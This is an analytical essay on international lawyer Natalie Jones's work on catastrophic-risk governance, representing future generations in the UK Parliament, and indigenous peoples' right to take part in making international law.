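# Natalie Jones on International Law and the Governance of Global Catastrophic Risk

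## Who Natalie Jones is and what international law covers

Natalie Jones is an international lawyer from New Zealand who studies how governments make decisions about catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity. She did much of this work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. She now works on climate and energy policy at the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank headquartered in Canada. International law consists mainly of the rules that states accept as binding between them. Jones has mostly studied who had a say in making those rules and who bears the burden of them, rather than which dangers they cover or miss.

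### From physics to climate law

Jones took a double degree in physics and law at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand while playing the violin in a professional orchestra. In an interview on her CSER staff page, *Dr Natalie Jones, Research Associate*, she traces her later work to one semester near the end of that degree, when she studied atmospheric dynamics, environmental law and the rights of indigenous peoples. She came to see climate change as a problem that no single discipline could solve and that was closely linked to human rights and the loss of land. Around the same time, a large earthquake devastated her city, and she saw how policy can magnify a "natural" disaster, which then worsens existing inequalities.

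In 2013 she attended COP19, the UN climate conference, as a youth delegate. Negotiators already argued a great deal about equity, since the countries that suffer first and worst from warming have done least to cause it. Jones was struck by a procedural inequity that people discussed less. She watched who got into the discussions, how others were excluded, and how their exclusion affected the text.

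That became the subject of her doctorate in international law at Cambridge. According to Hughes Hall, the Cambridge college where she has been a by-fellow, her doctorate was on the self-determination of peoples (a people's right to determine its political status and pursue its own development) and participation in intergovernmental organisations. She has also continued to watch negotiations first hand, reporting since 2017 for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, IISD's running record of environmental diplomacy, according to the Bulletin's profile of her. Hughes Hall says she has covered more than twenty UN meetings for it. While at Cambridge, she also helped found a cross-party group on future generations in the UK Parliament, and through it she met the researchers at CSER, where she took a postdoctoral post.

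At IISD she works on phasing out oil and gas production. A June 2026 press release, IISD's *Bonn Climate Talks* (2026), listed her as Senior Policy Advisor in the institute's Energy Program. It also listed her as available to journalists on subjects including the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change, so she still works on legal questions.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

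A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024), by Jones's CSER colleagues Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, puts the threshold at 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million deaths. Existential risks are the subset that would end human civilisation or cause human extinction.

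These definitions are unsettled, and the choice of threshold changes which events count. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collect the rival versions in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-risk office. An early definition set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. Kemp and co-authors later proposed the loss of 25% of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Covid-19, which killed about 7 million people on the official count and perhaps 20 million on higher estimates, could meet the early threshold but falls far short of the others. So does the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 5.4% of the people then alive on the highest estimate.

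The exact figure matters less to a lawyer than it might seem, because the existing rules do not depend on it. A biological attack that kills ten people falls under the same convention as one that kills a billion. Jones raises a different problem with the definitions. When asked in her CSER interview what challenges humanity faces, she replied that it depends on who "humanity" is, and that one has to ask for whom a risk is catastrophic. In her view, many people have long faced dire risks caused largely by the actions of a few.

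### Three ways to make a rule

A treaty is a written agreement, and it binds only the states that join it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but are not in breach of the treaty, because they never joined it.

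Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed a treaty. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it and accept that the law requires them to, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. Practice alone is not enough. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but no one thinks they have a legal duty to do so. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, began as a treaty. Rhodes and Kemp point out that states have since come to accept the prohibition as custom, so it applies to every state, including those that have not joined the later conventions on these weapons.

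Customary law is slow to address new dangers because there is little state practice involving a technology that no one has yet used. The International Court of Justice has affirmed a customary duty to avoid serious harm to other states' territory and to the environment beyond national borders. Rhodes and Kemp think the application of that duty to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it, is highly uncertain. They also doubt that the duty would deter a government that had decided to go ahead.

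Soft law consists of international standards that influence conduct without being legally binding. For example, in 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. Some read this as a moratorium, but it has no legal force, and the United States, one of the most likely developers of the technology, does not belong to the convention.

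### The treaty map

Around 2019, Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the main catastrophic risks and recorded which rules and institutions dealt with each. Jones was not a co-author. The table summarizes their findings on seven risks.

| Danger | Main dedicated treaties | Chief weakness, according to Rhodes and Kemp |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Several, including the NPT and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | Arsenals remain large enough to risk a nuclear winter; almost no provision for the aftermath |
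| Biological weapons and pandemics | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention; International Health Regulations | No verification of the weapons ban; many countries cannot contain a serious outbreak |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | Weak compliance; no plan for extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering | None | A 1976 convention on modifying the environment covers only military and hostile uses |
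| Advanced AI | None | Developers and expert groups fill the gap themselves |
| Asteroid impact | None | Good detection, little preparation for an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | None | No body with a mandate, no common system of alert levels |

A dedicated treaty can still be weak. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of around 500 staff, a yearly budget of about €70 million and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no inspections, because negotiations to create them failed in the early 2000s. Inspections are at least as necessary for biology, since the same laboratory and equipment can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon.

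The reverse is true of asteroids. No treaty deals specifically with them, but space agencies and astronomers share their data openly and have practised their response. Late in 2024 astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4, and its chance of hitting the Earth rose above 1%. Sundaram and Mani recount that this was the agreed threshold for an international warning network to act. The network informed governments and organised further observations, and by April 2025 it could rule the danger out. Volcanologists have far fewer resources, although on Rhodes and Kemp's figures a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact once in several hundred thousand.

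Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses or look ahead for new threats across all these areas. They also criticise the climate treaties for focusing on the warming that scientists think most likely, with no dedicated means of responding quickly if the climate nears a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change becomes hard to stop. They call for research into "tail risk treaties" that would deal with improbable but disastrous outcomes for the climate and other environmental systems.

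They name this idea without working it out. Since they link it to early warning signals, they probably mean a treaty whose obligations tighten when the signals appear. Someone would have to decide which signals count, who interprets them, and what states must do in response. These questions were easy to answer for the asteroid network, because astronomers can calculate the odds of a collision and the trigger required nothing more than closer observation. A climate treaty that required cuts in oil production when scientists issued a warning would demand far more of governments, and they would find the evidence easier to dispute.

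Parts of the map are out of date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving those arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). In May, the NPT's members ended their review conference without agreement for the third time in a row, Lederer's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports. On AI, Sundaram and Mani still found a notable gap in 2025. A UN General Assembly resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), supports human control over nuclear command systems and puts the risks of AI in those systems on the Assembly's next agenda, but it is soft law.

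### What Jones adds

Jones has left treaty-by-treaty surveys of gaps to others. CSER's list of her work consists of a paper on future generations, a journal section on population ethics and several reports on fossil fuels. In her interview she adds the governance of negative emissions (removing carbon dioxide from the air), waste regulation and the law on onshore wind farms. Neither list includes a survey of that kind or a study of arms control.

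She has worked on one of the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp identify, which is that the Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. It addresses emissions but not the coal, oil and gas that governments allow companies to extract. Jones and three co-authors wrote a report, *Tapping the potential of NDCs and LT-LEDS to address fossil fuel production*, on how countries could use their national climate plans under the agreement (NDCs and LT-LEDS) to address this production. Working within an existing treaty is less ambitious than drafting a new one, but it does not have to wait for states to negotiate.

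Her more general contribution is a set of questions that can be asked about any risk in the table: who takes part in making policy on it, who should but doesn't, and why not? She gives practical reasons for asking them. Decision-makers who leave people out may miss information those people have, and the resulting policy may lack legitimacy and credibility. The burdens may also fall unfairly on those who were absent.

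Asteroid deflection is another example, though not one of Jones's. The group that plans deflection missions admits only members that can contribute to a space mission. Rhodes and Kemp see little problem with this for now, because the group's work goes to the UN committee on outer space, which is open to every UN member state. But a deflection that partly failed could move the point of impact from one country to another, and the second country might not have belonged to the group that chose the plan.

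Wider participation may not lead to better decisions about catastrophic risks, because if more participants means more vetoes, agreement could be harder to reach. The NPT has 191 parties, its review conferences work by consensus, and the last three have ended without agreement. Much depends on the kind of voice participants have, since a right to be heard, or to have one's interests represented, is much weaker than a right to block. A seat for every state also does not give a voice to everyone a decision affects, because a government may speak poorly for an indigenous people within its borders, and people not yet born have no delegation.

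Jones has addressed these absences in three bodies of work. The first, a 2018 paper with Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, is about representing future generations in British policy-making. The second grew out of her doctorate and argues for a right of peoples, especially indigenous peoples, to take part in making international law. The third, a 2023 chapter, treats global justice, meaning fairness between and within countries, as necessary for treaties on catastrophic risk to work.

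## Representing future generations in the UK Parliament, 2017 to 2026

In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018) asked how the British Parliament could take account of people not yet born. They wrote the paper as students, presented it at a CSER conference in 2016 and published it in the journal *Futures* in February 2018. By then they had helped set up a cross-party group in Parliament, the paper's first recommendation. A 2024 reprint adds notes on what followed.

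The paper starts from the premise that governments concentrate on short-term concerns and so neglect catastrophic risks. Preventing a global catastrophe also benefits the whole world, but the country that pays for prevention gets only a small share of the benefit. Many of the people who would gain do not exist yet and have no voice in politics. Jones and colleagues therefore expect both markets and governments to do too little.

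The other premise is that society cares about the interests of future generations. Jones and her co-authors acknowledge a philosophical difficulty with this premise, which Derek Parfit made famous. Today's policies affect who has children and when, so a person born under a harmful policy might never have existed without it, which makes it hard to say that the policy made that person worse off. They leave the puzzle to philosophers and note that several theories of justice between generations may support the premise anyway.

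### Six attempts

To find out what works, they compared six public bodies that represent future generations. They judged each by its impact on present decisions, whether it increased public and political discussion of the issue, and how long it lasted.

| Body | Dates | Main powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Advises parliament and government | Still running |
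| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Could propose laws and, in effect, veto them | Lapsed after its first commissioner |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Research and public events | Running when the paper appeared |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigated complaints and went to court | Merged into a general ombudsman's office, with far less power |
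| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Advises and trains civil servants | Still running |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | Still in office |

Finland's committee does best in the comparison. It consists of 17 members of parliament, chosen in proportion to party strength, who respond every four years to a government report on the country's future. They cannot block a law, but governments have tended to adopt their responses. The Hungarian commissioner brought over 200 substantive cases a year to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and won many of them. Singapore's centre teaches officials to look for weak early signs of large changes, a method well suited to catastrophic risk. But Jones and colleagues doubt that Britain could copy it, because one party has governed Singapore for half a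 century and has less reason to worry about the next election.

None of the three measures tests whether a body speaks faithfully for future people. In *Enfranchising the future*, a 2019 review of this field, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain why that is difficult. People not yet born cannot choose a representative or dismiss a bad one. Nobody knows exactly what they will want, and they will disagree among themselves. A representative could therefore pursue a personal agenda while claiming to speak for them. One proposal in the literature is to appoint independent experts and trust them to act as future people would. Another is to let a court decide who may speak for them, as the Supreme Court of the Philippines did in 1993 when it allowed a group of children to sue over logging on behalf of later generations.

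### Power against survival

The paper's main finding is that politicians get rid of bodies that gain too much power too early, while the bodies they tolerate are too weak to bring about the changes future generations need.

The evidence for the first half of the claim comes mainly from Israel and Hungary, where other factors were also involved. Israel's commission had a five-year mandate, and when it ended parliament appointed no successor, apparently to save money, although members also complained that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. In Hungary, the newly elected Fidesz party wrote a new constitution that merged four commissioners on different subjects, including the one for future generations, into one. Jones and colleagues infer that the commissioner's interventions had probably created pressure to weaken the office. The office still existed in January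 2018. In *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, Hanton describes meeting a head of department from Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations, who was campaigning for cleaner air, at the British group's launch that month.

Governments have abolished weak bodies too. The paper describes the UK's Sustainable Development Commission, which could analyse and criticise government plans but not stop them. The government abolished it in 2010, and could do so easily because no statute protected the commission's independence.

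Wales matters more to the argument than the paper allows. The paper describes the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding on public bodies under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. The Act only requires a public body to take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on another way of dealing with the matter. The body must publish its response. If the recommendations were binding, a strong body would by now have survived for ten years, and the dilemma would look doubtful. But the commissioner is another body with modest powers that politicians have tolerated, so correcting the mistake helps the paper's case.

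I would therefore keep only a weaker form of the finding, that real power creates enemies but a lack of power gives little protection. Jones and colleagues also credit the success of Finland's committee to early support from the public and all parties, and to its members being parliamentarians. Early support is not enough, though, since Hungary's commissioner also had it.

### Seven modest recommendations

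Faced with the dilemma, they chose proposals that British politicians might accept. The first was an All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG), a group of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no formal powers. It would build cross-party support and give researchers and charities access to MPs and peers. The second was a legal duty to describe the long-term risks of every government bill in the explanatory notes that accompany it. They also wanted research institutes to form an expert panel to advise government, and any future British Bill of Rights to include rights for later generations.

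In the longer term they wanted a joint committee of MPs and peers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks every government bill for compatibility with human rights. The new committee would check every government bill against the interests of future generations and investigate whether departments consider those interests. It would have no power to stop a bill, though it could embarrass the government.

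The sixth recommendation was to give any such institution an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental ones. In support, Jones and colleagues state that only Israel's commission had a mandate covering technological risk and that the other bodies considered only environmental risks. This contradicts their own case studies, in which they report that Finland's committee must cover the implications of technological development for society and that Singapore's centre studied automation. Their better point is that a general remit does not ensure attention to catastrophe. The closest thing they found to an explicit reference to existential risk was a passage on the possible harms of genetic engineering in the notes to Israel's law.

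Lastly, they called on civil society to mobilise across party lines, since the successful bodies had all had that kind of support.

Jones and colleagues rejected a much bolder plan from Read (2012), who proposed in *Guardians of the Future* a third house of Parliament made up of ordinary citizens, selected at random like a jury. These guardians could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of old ones. Jones and colleagues replied that institutions with vetoes had not lasted long, and they shared another critic's concerns about selection by lot. But only one of the six bodies they discussed, Israel's, had a veto, and a single case is weak evidence for ruling out a whole class of institutions. Tyler John and William MacAskill have since defended legislative houses for future generations in *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays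 for philanthropists.

Jones and colleagues concede that the seven proposals may be too small for the danger, but argue that a small step is better than none and may provide a foundation for more radical change. This is reasonable as long as small steps do not replace larger ones. They saw that risk themselves when they turned down a proposal for an annual parliamentary day on future generations, because a token gesture could breed complacency. An APPG works all year, but a government could treat it as a token in much the same way.

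### The group in Parliament

The APPG for Future Generations registered in October 2017 and launched on 22 January 2018. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, chaired it, and seventeen other MPs and peers joined, including the astronomer Martin Rees. Jones helped coordinate the group's student-run secretariat at CSER. She said in CSER's report of the launch that future generations had "neither a voice nor a vote".

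Some of the group's guests doubted its approach. According to Hanton, Rees said that change was unlikely to start with politicians and would need a large public movement, as gay rights had. David Runciman, then head of politics at Cambridge, went further and argued that democracy gives power to people alive now, most of whom prefer benefits today. He thought that a search for consensus would be drowned out because important decisions are always contentious. His view directly challenges the paper, which relies on cross-party agreement to sustain new bodies.

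The group took up technological risk on 19 July 2018, when it held a meeting on AI safety in the House of Commons, which CSER summarised. Edward Felten, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, expected AI to remain narrow, with each system competent in its own domain, and to bring a series of small shocks. The general-purpose systems built since then do not fit that forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the meeting that there was a real chance of general AI within a few decades, and that too few resources went into keeping it under human control. CSER's Shahar Avin argued that algorithms are nearly impossible to regulate because ideas spread, but that the hardware they run on is easier to regulate because it is concentrated in certain countries. Governments would first have to learn much more about how people were using that hardware, he said.

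The best evidence on what the group achieved is *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), by Sam Hilton, who ran the secretariat from 2019 to early 2021. He started with about £30,000. Membership rose from 23 to 100 parliamentarians in under two years, making the group one of the largest of its kind in Parliament, according to Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, an assessment written for donors.

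The group's main success was on risk planning. It supported Rees in a successful call for a one-year House of Lords committee on how the government assesses and prepares for extreme risks. The government accepted many of the committee's suggestions and now assesses some risks over five years instead of two. Its public risk register still leaves out super-volcanoes and AI, although other official documents discuss AI. Hilton lowered his rating of the impact from high to medium. He credits the group with half of the outside work behind the changes, and sees a 67% chance that they would not have happened without it. These are an insider's guesses about his own work, but he gives reasons for them and revised several downwards.

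His account is also relevant to the worry that representatives will pursue their own agendas. Under Hilton, the group worked on pandemics and national risk management, which he says matched both his own interests and those of its members. When a colleague with a defence background took over, it turned to Ukraine and scenario planning. All of these subjects matter to future people, but nobody could ask them which they would put first, and the choice depended a good deal on who was on the staff.

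In early 2024 the only person running the group's secretariat had to step away because of a family emergency, and there was no money for a replacement. The group dropped off the register in March, though no politician had attacked it. Parliament was tightening its rules at the time, and mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) counted 722 groups on the register in early March and 444 a month later. One new rule required at least 20 members, but the group had 100 three years earlier, so it probably met that requirement. Parliament had no group for the long term for more than a year and a half, until this one registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

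### Bills and committees since 2018

The APPG also tried to go beyond the paper's modest programme. In October 2019 it circulated *Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill*, which suggested following the Welsh Act. Lord Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine and a co-chair of the group, used it to draft a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill. He introduced it as a private member's bill, which is proposed by an individual member rather than the government. Like most private member's bills, it did not become law.

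The idea looked more promising in Scotland, where the government announced plans in 2021 for a future generations commissioner. Hilton at first gave the APPG 95% of the credit. A public consultation in 2023 found support for a duty on public bodies to think long-term but mixed views on a commissioner. By December 2025 Hilton thought new legislation was somewhat unlikely, and he had cut the APPG's share of the credit to 45%.

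Ministers have not adopted the duty to describe long-term risks, but a similar idea has gained senior backing. In May 2024 the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees, called for assessments of how policies affect different generations, a yearly report on long-term trends, and a parliamentary Committee for the Future. The Liaison Committee's report came out at a poor time, just before Parliament dissolved for a general election. School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*, by an adviser to the committee's inquiry, describes the proposals with enthusiasm.

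The school, a non-profit that promotes long-term policy, has campaigned for the new committee since then. MPs and peers discussed it in September 2025 and again at a larger meeting in the Commons on 17 March 2026. Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully wrote afterwards, in *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy* (2026), that Parliament could create it "within the year". There is no sign so far that it has. In September 2026 the Liaison Committee opened a review of what select committees are for (UK Parliament, *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures*, 2026), which may give the campaign an opportunity.

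A Committee for the Future would resemble Finland's more than the joint committee proposed in the 2018 paper. It would question the government's strategy and consult citizens, whereas Jones and colleagues wanted a committee to check every bill. According to Local Government Lawyer, the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the Liaison Committee that the electoral cycle gives MPs a strong incentive to investigate particular events, such as the collapse of a company, over longer-term questions. MPs on a new committee would have the same incentive unless its remit ruled out such inquiries.

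The UK Youth Climate Coalition's *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026) supports the committee, provided that it includes youth participation from the start. This would involve members of the public who will live with the results, but young people are a different constituency from the unborn. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that people alive now, even young ones, may prefer climate policies that protect them soon over emissions cuts whose benefits come much later.

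The paper's remaining recommendations have had mixed results. The government introduced a Bill of Rights in 2022 but dropped it the next year, so Parliament could not use it to add rights for future generations. The research institutes do not appear to have formed a joint advisory panel, and one of those the paper named, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. The APPG included catastrophic and existential risks in its statement of aims, but no body with formal powers has the explicit mandate on technology that Jones and colleagues wanted. Civil society has done more, and over twenty organisations now back the campaign for a Committee for the Future. Their plans for 2026 included establishing an APPG, although the one that Jones helped to found was already running again.

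In September 2024, governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the UN Summit of the Future, promising to take the interests of later generations into account in their decisions. The declaration is soft law and creates no new office to represent those generations. Campaigners had proposed a UN High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2012, but governments did not create one, and in 2024 they only took note of the Secretary-General's suggestion of a special envoy. The dilemma that Jones and her co-authors found in national parliaments is more acute at the UN, because a state can refuse to accept an institution before it exists.

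## A right of peoples to take part in making international law, 2021 to 2026

Indigenous peoples have been asking international bodies for a hearing for about a century. In 1923 Deskaheh, a leader of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, went to Geneva to ask the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, to admit the Haudenosaunee as an independent nation and to consider Canada's breaches of their treaties. Persia, Panama, Estonia and Ireland asked for an opinion from the international court of the time. Canada and Britain objected, and the League never heard Deskaheh in person. Canada then deposed the Haudenosaunee's hereditary council, and Deskaheh died in exile in New York.

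Jones opens *Self-Determination as Voice* (2024), her book on how indigenous peoples take part in international decisions, with this story. Indigenous leaders today can expect a welcome at many UN meetings, and Jones asks whether states are legally required to offer it or do so as a courtesy.

Over time, Jones has moved closer to saying that the right already exists. In her doctoral thesis, *Towards a right of peoples to participation in global governance* (written between 2016 and 2019), she concluded that it was "not (yet)" part of existing law. In her 2021 article in the *British Yearbook of International Law*, *Self-Determination and the Right of Peoples to Participate in International Law-Making*, she argues that the logic of existing law justifies the right, and proposes wording for the right and its accompanying duties. In the book, she adds evidence from four decades of practice and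 finds it arguable that the right already exists.

### The argument from domination

Jones sets out the reasoning most fully in the book's first chapter, *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination*. Self-determination began as a political principle and entered the law with the UN Charter. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that colonised peoples had a right to independence. Jones argues that each specific rule on self-determination has developed as a remedy for a relationship in which others dominated a people.

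The remedy of 1960 did not cover indigenous peoples. States applied it to the overseas colonies of Western powers, and the new states kept their colonial borders, so indigenous peoples inside them came under new rulers. Jones sees the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), adopted in 2007, as a remedy for that omission. It recognises that indigenous peoples also have a right to self-determination, but does not authorise them to break up existing states.

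If the law develops in this way, a new kind of domination requires a new remedy. Jones takes her definition of domination from the philosophers Philip Pettit and Iris Marion Young. One agent dominates another when it can interfere with the other's choices without considering the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does so. Jones argues that groups of states, and the organisations they have created, dominate indigenous peoples in this sense.

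Her clearest example is the European Economic Community's 1983 ban on imports of seal-pup skins. Lawmakers do not seem to have expected the ban to harm indigenous hunters, and they even described traditional hunting as legitimate in the preamble. But the European market for seal fur collapsed, and the Inuit lost cash income they depended on. A later version exempted Inuit hunting, but it came after the market had disappeared. The Canadian Inuit lived outside the Community, so none of the governments that made the decision was accountable to them.

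Other bodies have similar power. States negotiate at the World Intellectual Property Organization over who may exploit traditional knowledge, such as knowledge of medicinal plants. The International Seabed Authority writes rules for deep-sea mining that are likely to affect coastal and island peoples.

The definition of domination is very broad. A fishing town in a small country may be just as exposed to a distant regulator as an Inuit village. If exposure alone created a legal right to participate, almost everyone would have one. Jones's argument avoids this result only because self-determination belongs to peoples. It therefore needs two premises, that international bodies dominate indigenous peoples and that these peoples already hold a right that the domination infringes.

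### Why a vote at home is not enough

Governments could reply that indigenous peoples already have a voice through their own states, and that a second voice abroad would give them "two bites of the apple". Jones accepts that a state can represent an indigenous people well, for instance when their interests broadly coincide and the people has consented, but she thinks this is uncommon. She also argues that an indigenous people's right to self-determination distinguishes it from a trade union or a political party, which has to accept losing some domestic arguments.

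That distinction alone does not settle the matter, because a people might exercise its right by bargaining with its own government, which could then speak for both. Jones's practical reasons are more persuasive. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and no single government can speak for them all. Ministers and diplomats usually conduct foreign policy, and a few reserved seats in parliament give a people little control over them. International organisations also delegate decisions to secretariats and boards on which a given state may have no representative. And some states do not let indigenous peoples participate in decisions even at home.

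The other existing channel is accreditation as a non-governmental organisation (NGO). Thousands of NGOs attend UN meetings as observers, and some indigenous organisations, including the Saami Council and Canada's Assembly of First Nations, have used this route, but many others cannot. To obtain consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, an organisation needs a headquarters, an executive officer, a written constitution, a registration certificate and a financial statement. An indigenous people may govern itself through oral tradition and have none of these. Other indigenous peoples govern territory and do not want to call themselves non-governmental.

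Jones also objects in principle that a system based on individual rights tends to favour groups that are already numerous or well funded. Far more NGOs come from rich countries than from poor ones. Many states have dealt with the same problem at home by adding group rights, such as reserved seats, to individual voting rights, and she wants the international system to do the same. The interview in the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's *Dr Natalie Jones* traces this idea to the 2013 climate talks, where the indigenous delegates struck her as different from the farmers, trade unionists and women's groups because they had come as peoples, exercising collective rights.

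The right she derives would cover any intergovernmental activity that concerns an indigenous people's self-determination, including making laws, policies and standards. States and international organisations would have a duty to make participation possible.

So far the argument concerns how the law should develop to be consistent with its own history. The second chapter, *Finding Support for Indigenous Peoples' Participation in the Sources of International Law*, examines whether it has developed that way. Jones acknowledges that courts and expert bodies have read self-determination as a right to participate in national decisions, but not necessarily in international ones. No treaty fills this gap, so she looks for a customary rule in what states and international organisations do.

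### Forty years of practice

The practice began in 1982, when the UN set up a Working Group on Indigenous Populations at the lowest level of its system. A Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues followed in 2000, and an Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. The trend intensified after UNDRIP. Jones's survey covers UNESCO, the UN's committee on food security, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, development banks and funds, and regional arrangements from the Arctic to the Andes.

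Article 41 of UNDRIP is the provision closest to her proposed rule. It calls on UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations to establish "ways and means of ensuring participation of indigenous peoples on issues affecting them". It does not specify how much participation is enough. Jones describes a spectrum with exclusive indigenous control over a decision at one end and power-sharing with states near it. At the other end are invitations to consultations, a single seat on a committee or a purely advisory role.

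Most of the practice falls towards the weaker end. Jones finds that the more powerful a body is, the less say indigenous peoples tend to have in it. Even where indigenous peoples take part in the discussion as equals, states usually make the final decision. Travel costs and logistics keep many representatives away.

In 2018 the members of the UN climate convention gave its Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform a working group of fourteen, with seven places for states and seven for indigenous organisations. That is near the power-sharing end of the spectrum, but the group does not negotiate climate treaties. The platform matters to Jones because some states, and the convention's governing conference as a whole, have stated that UNDRIP requires indigenous participation in it. She concludes that states are beginning to accept that the law requires such participation.

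### Nicholson's objections

The Australian international lawyer Rowan Nicholson disputes that inference. In *An Indigenous Right to Be Heard on the International Stage?*, a largely admiring review, Nicholson (2024) points out that UNDRIP is not binding. A government that says UNDRIP requires participation may only be describing the text of Article 41 correctly. That does not amount to *opinio juris*, which means accepting a legal obligation. Australia, for example, wanted the platform to work in line with UNDRIP but does not regard UNDRIP as binding law. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote, but Nicholson thinks the same problem affects every statement that mentions only UNDRIP. He accepts that she has some clear instances of *opinio juris*, but complains that she mixes them with statements that probably do not qualify.

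Jones's own findings further support him. She reports that officials mostly justify indigenous participation by its usefulness, since indigenous knowledge helps an organisation do its job. A government that invites people because they are useful need not believe it is obliged to, and could stop when they are no longer useful. Jones also relied on documents and public statements and did not interview officials or indigenous participants, so she has little access to what governments privately believe about their obligations.

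The bodies in Jones's survey deal with the environment, development, human rights and regional affairs. Bodies that make economic rules, such as the World Trade Organization, have mostly excluded indigenous peoples. Jones reports this exclusion as a barrier to self-determination. Nicholson's other objection is that it is also evidence against the rule, because custom requires widespread and consistent practice, and states may want to remain free to include indigenous peoples where it suits them.

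The practice Jones has collected better supports a right limited to bodies on human rights and the environment than the broader right she derives from self-determination. But that limit would fit her theory less well. If states owe indigenous peoples a voice because collective power can dominate them, the obligation should apply to trade negotiations at least as much as to a committee on traditional knowledge.

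How serious this is depends on how strong her claim is. In the passage Nicholson quotes, she says only that a customary rule arguably "exists, or is at least emerging". He calls his objections quibbles for that reason, and doubts that anyone can be categorical either way. The abstract of her concluding chapter, *Conclusion*, goes further, referring to the conclusion that the right "is part of customary international law". The evidence justifies the more cautious claim. Nicholson has no doubt that soft law on indigenous participation exists and that organisations keep adding to it.

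Jones's deeper worry is that states can point to the indigenous delegates in the room to make a decision look fair while the taking of land and resources continues. She calls this an "illusion of inclusion", and asks whether participation may in part protect the colonial structures it appears to correct. This would not make the right invalid or participation pointless, but it leads her to look beyond seats in existing bodies. One possibility she raises is a category of membership for indigenous peoples in the UN General Assembly. When she wrote, talks on even the more modest step of giving them a status there separate from that of NGOs had stalled.

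### The biodiversity talks of 2026

The most important development since the book appeared is in the Convention on Biological Diversity. At a 2024 summit in Colombia, its members created a permanent body on Article 8(j), the provision that protects the traditional knowledge of indigenous and local communities. They agreed on the body's operating rules, the Sevan Guidelines, in Yerevan on 31 October 2026. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) describes the negotiations as intensive. Mongabay's *Indigenous peoples and local communities solidify decision-making powers at COP17* (2026) presents the result as giving these communities a stronger role in the convention's decisions.

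The new body strengthens Jones's case on practice because it is permanent and belongs to a major treaty. It helps less on *opinio juris*, unless states created it because they believed they were legally required to. It is also a subsidiary body, so the states party to the convention still take the final decisions.

Some indigenous representatives were unhappy with the talks. Eirik Larsen, who heads the Saami Council's human rights unit, told the Swedish newspaper *Syre* that they looked like a coordinated attack on indigenous peoples' distinct legal status (Westerlund 2026, *Var COP17 ett historiskt genombrott för urfolk*). Under Jones's theory, that status matters most. Local communities may have excellent reasons to be heard, but being local does not in itself give them a right to self-determination. If states treat the two groups as one category of participant, indigenous peoples could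 lose their legal argument for a permanent place even as they gain one.

Progress has also varied between treaties. Eco-Business' *'COP30 is not over'* describes Brazil's indigenous movement as having no seat in the climate negotiations and relying instead on marches and policy proposals.

### From peoples to existential risk

Jones also applied this "participatory angle", as she called it in her interview with CSER, to existential risk. She gave three reasons for wider participation in that field: information, legitimacy and fair burdens.

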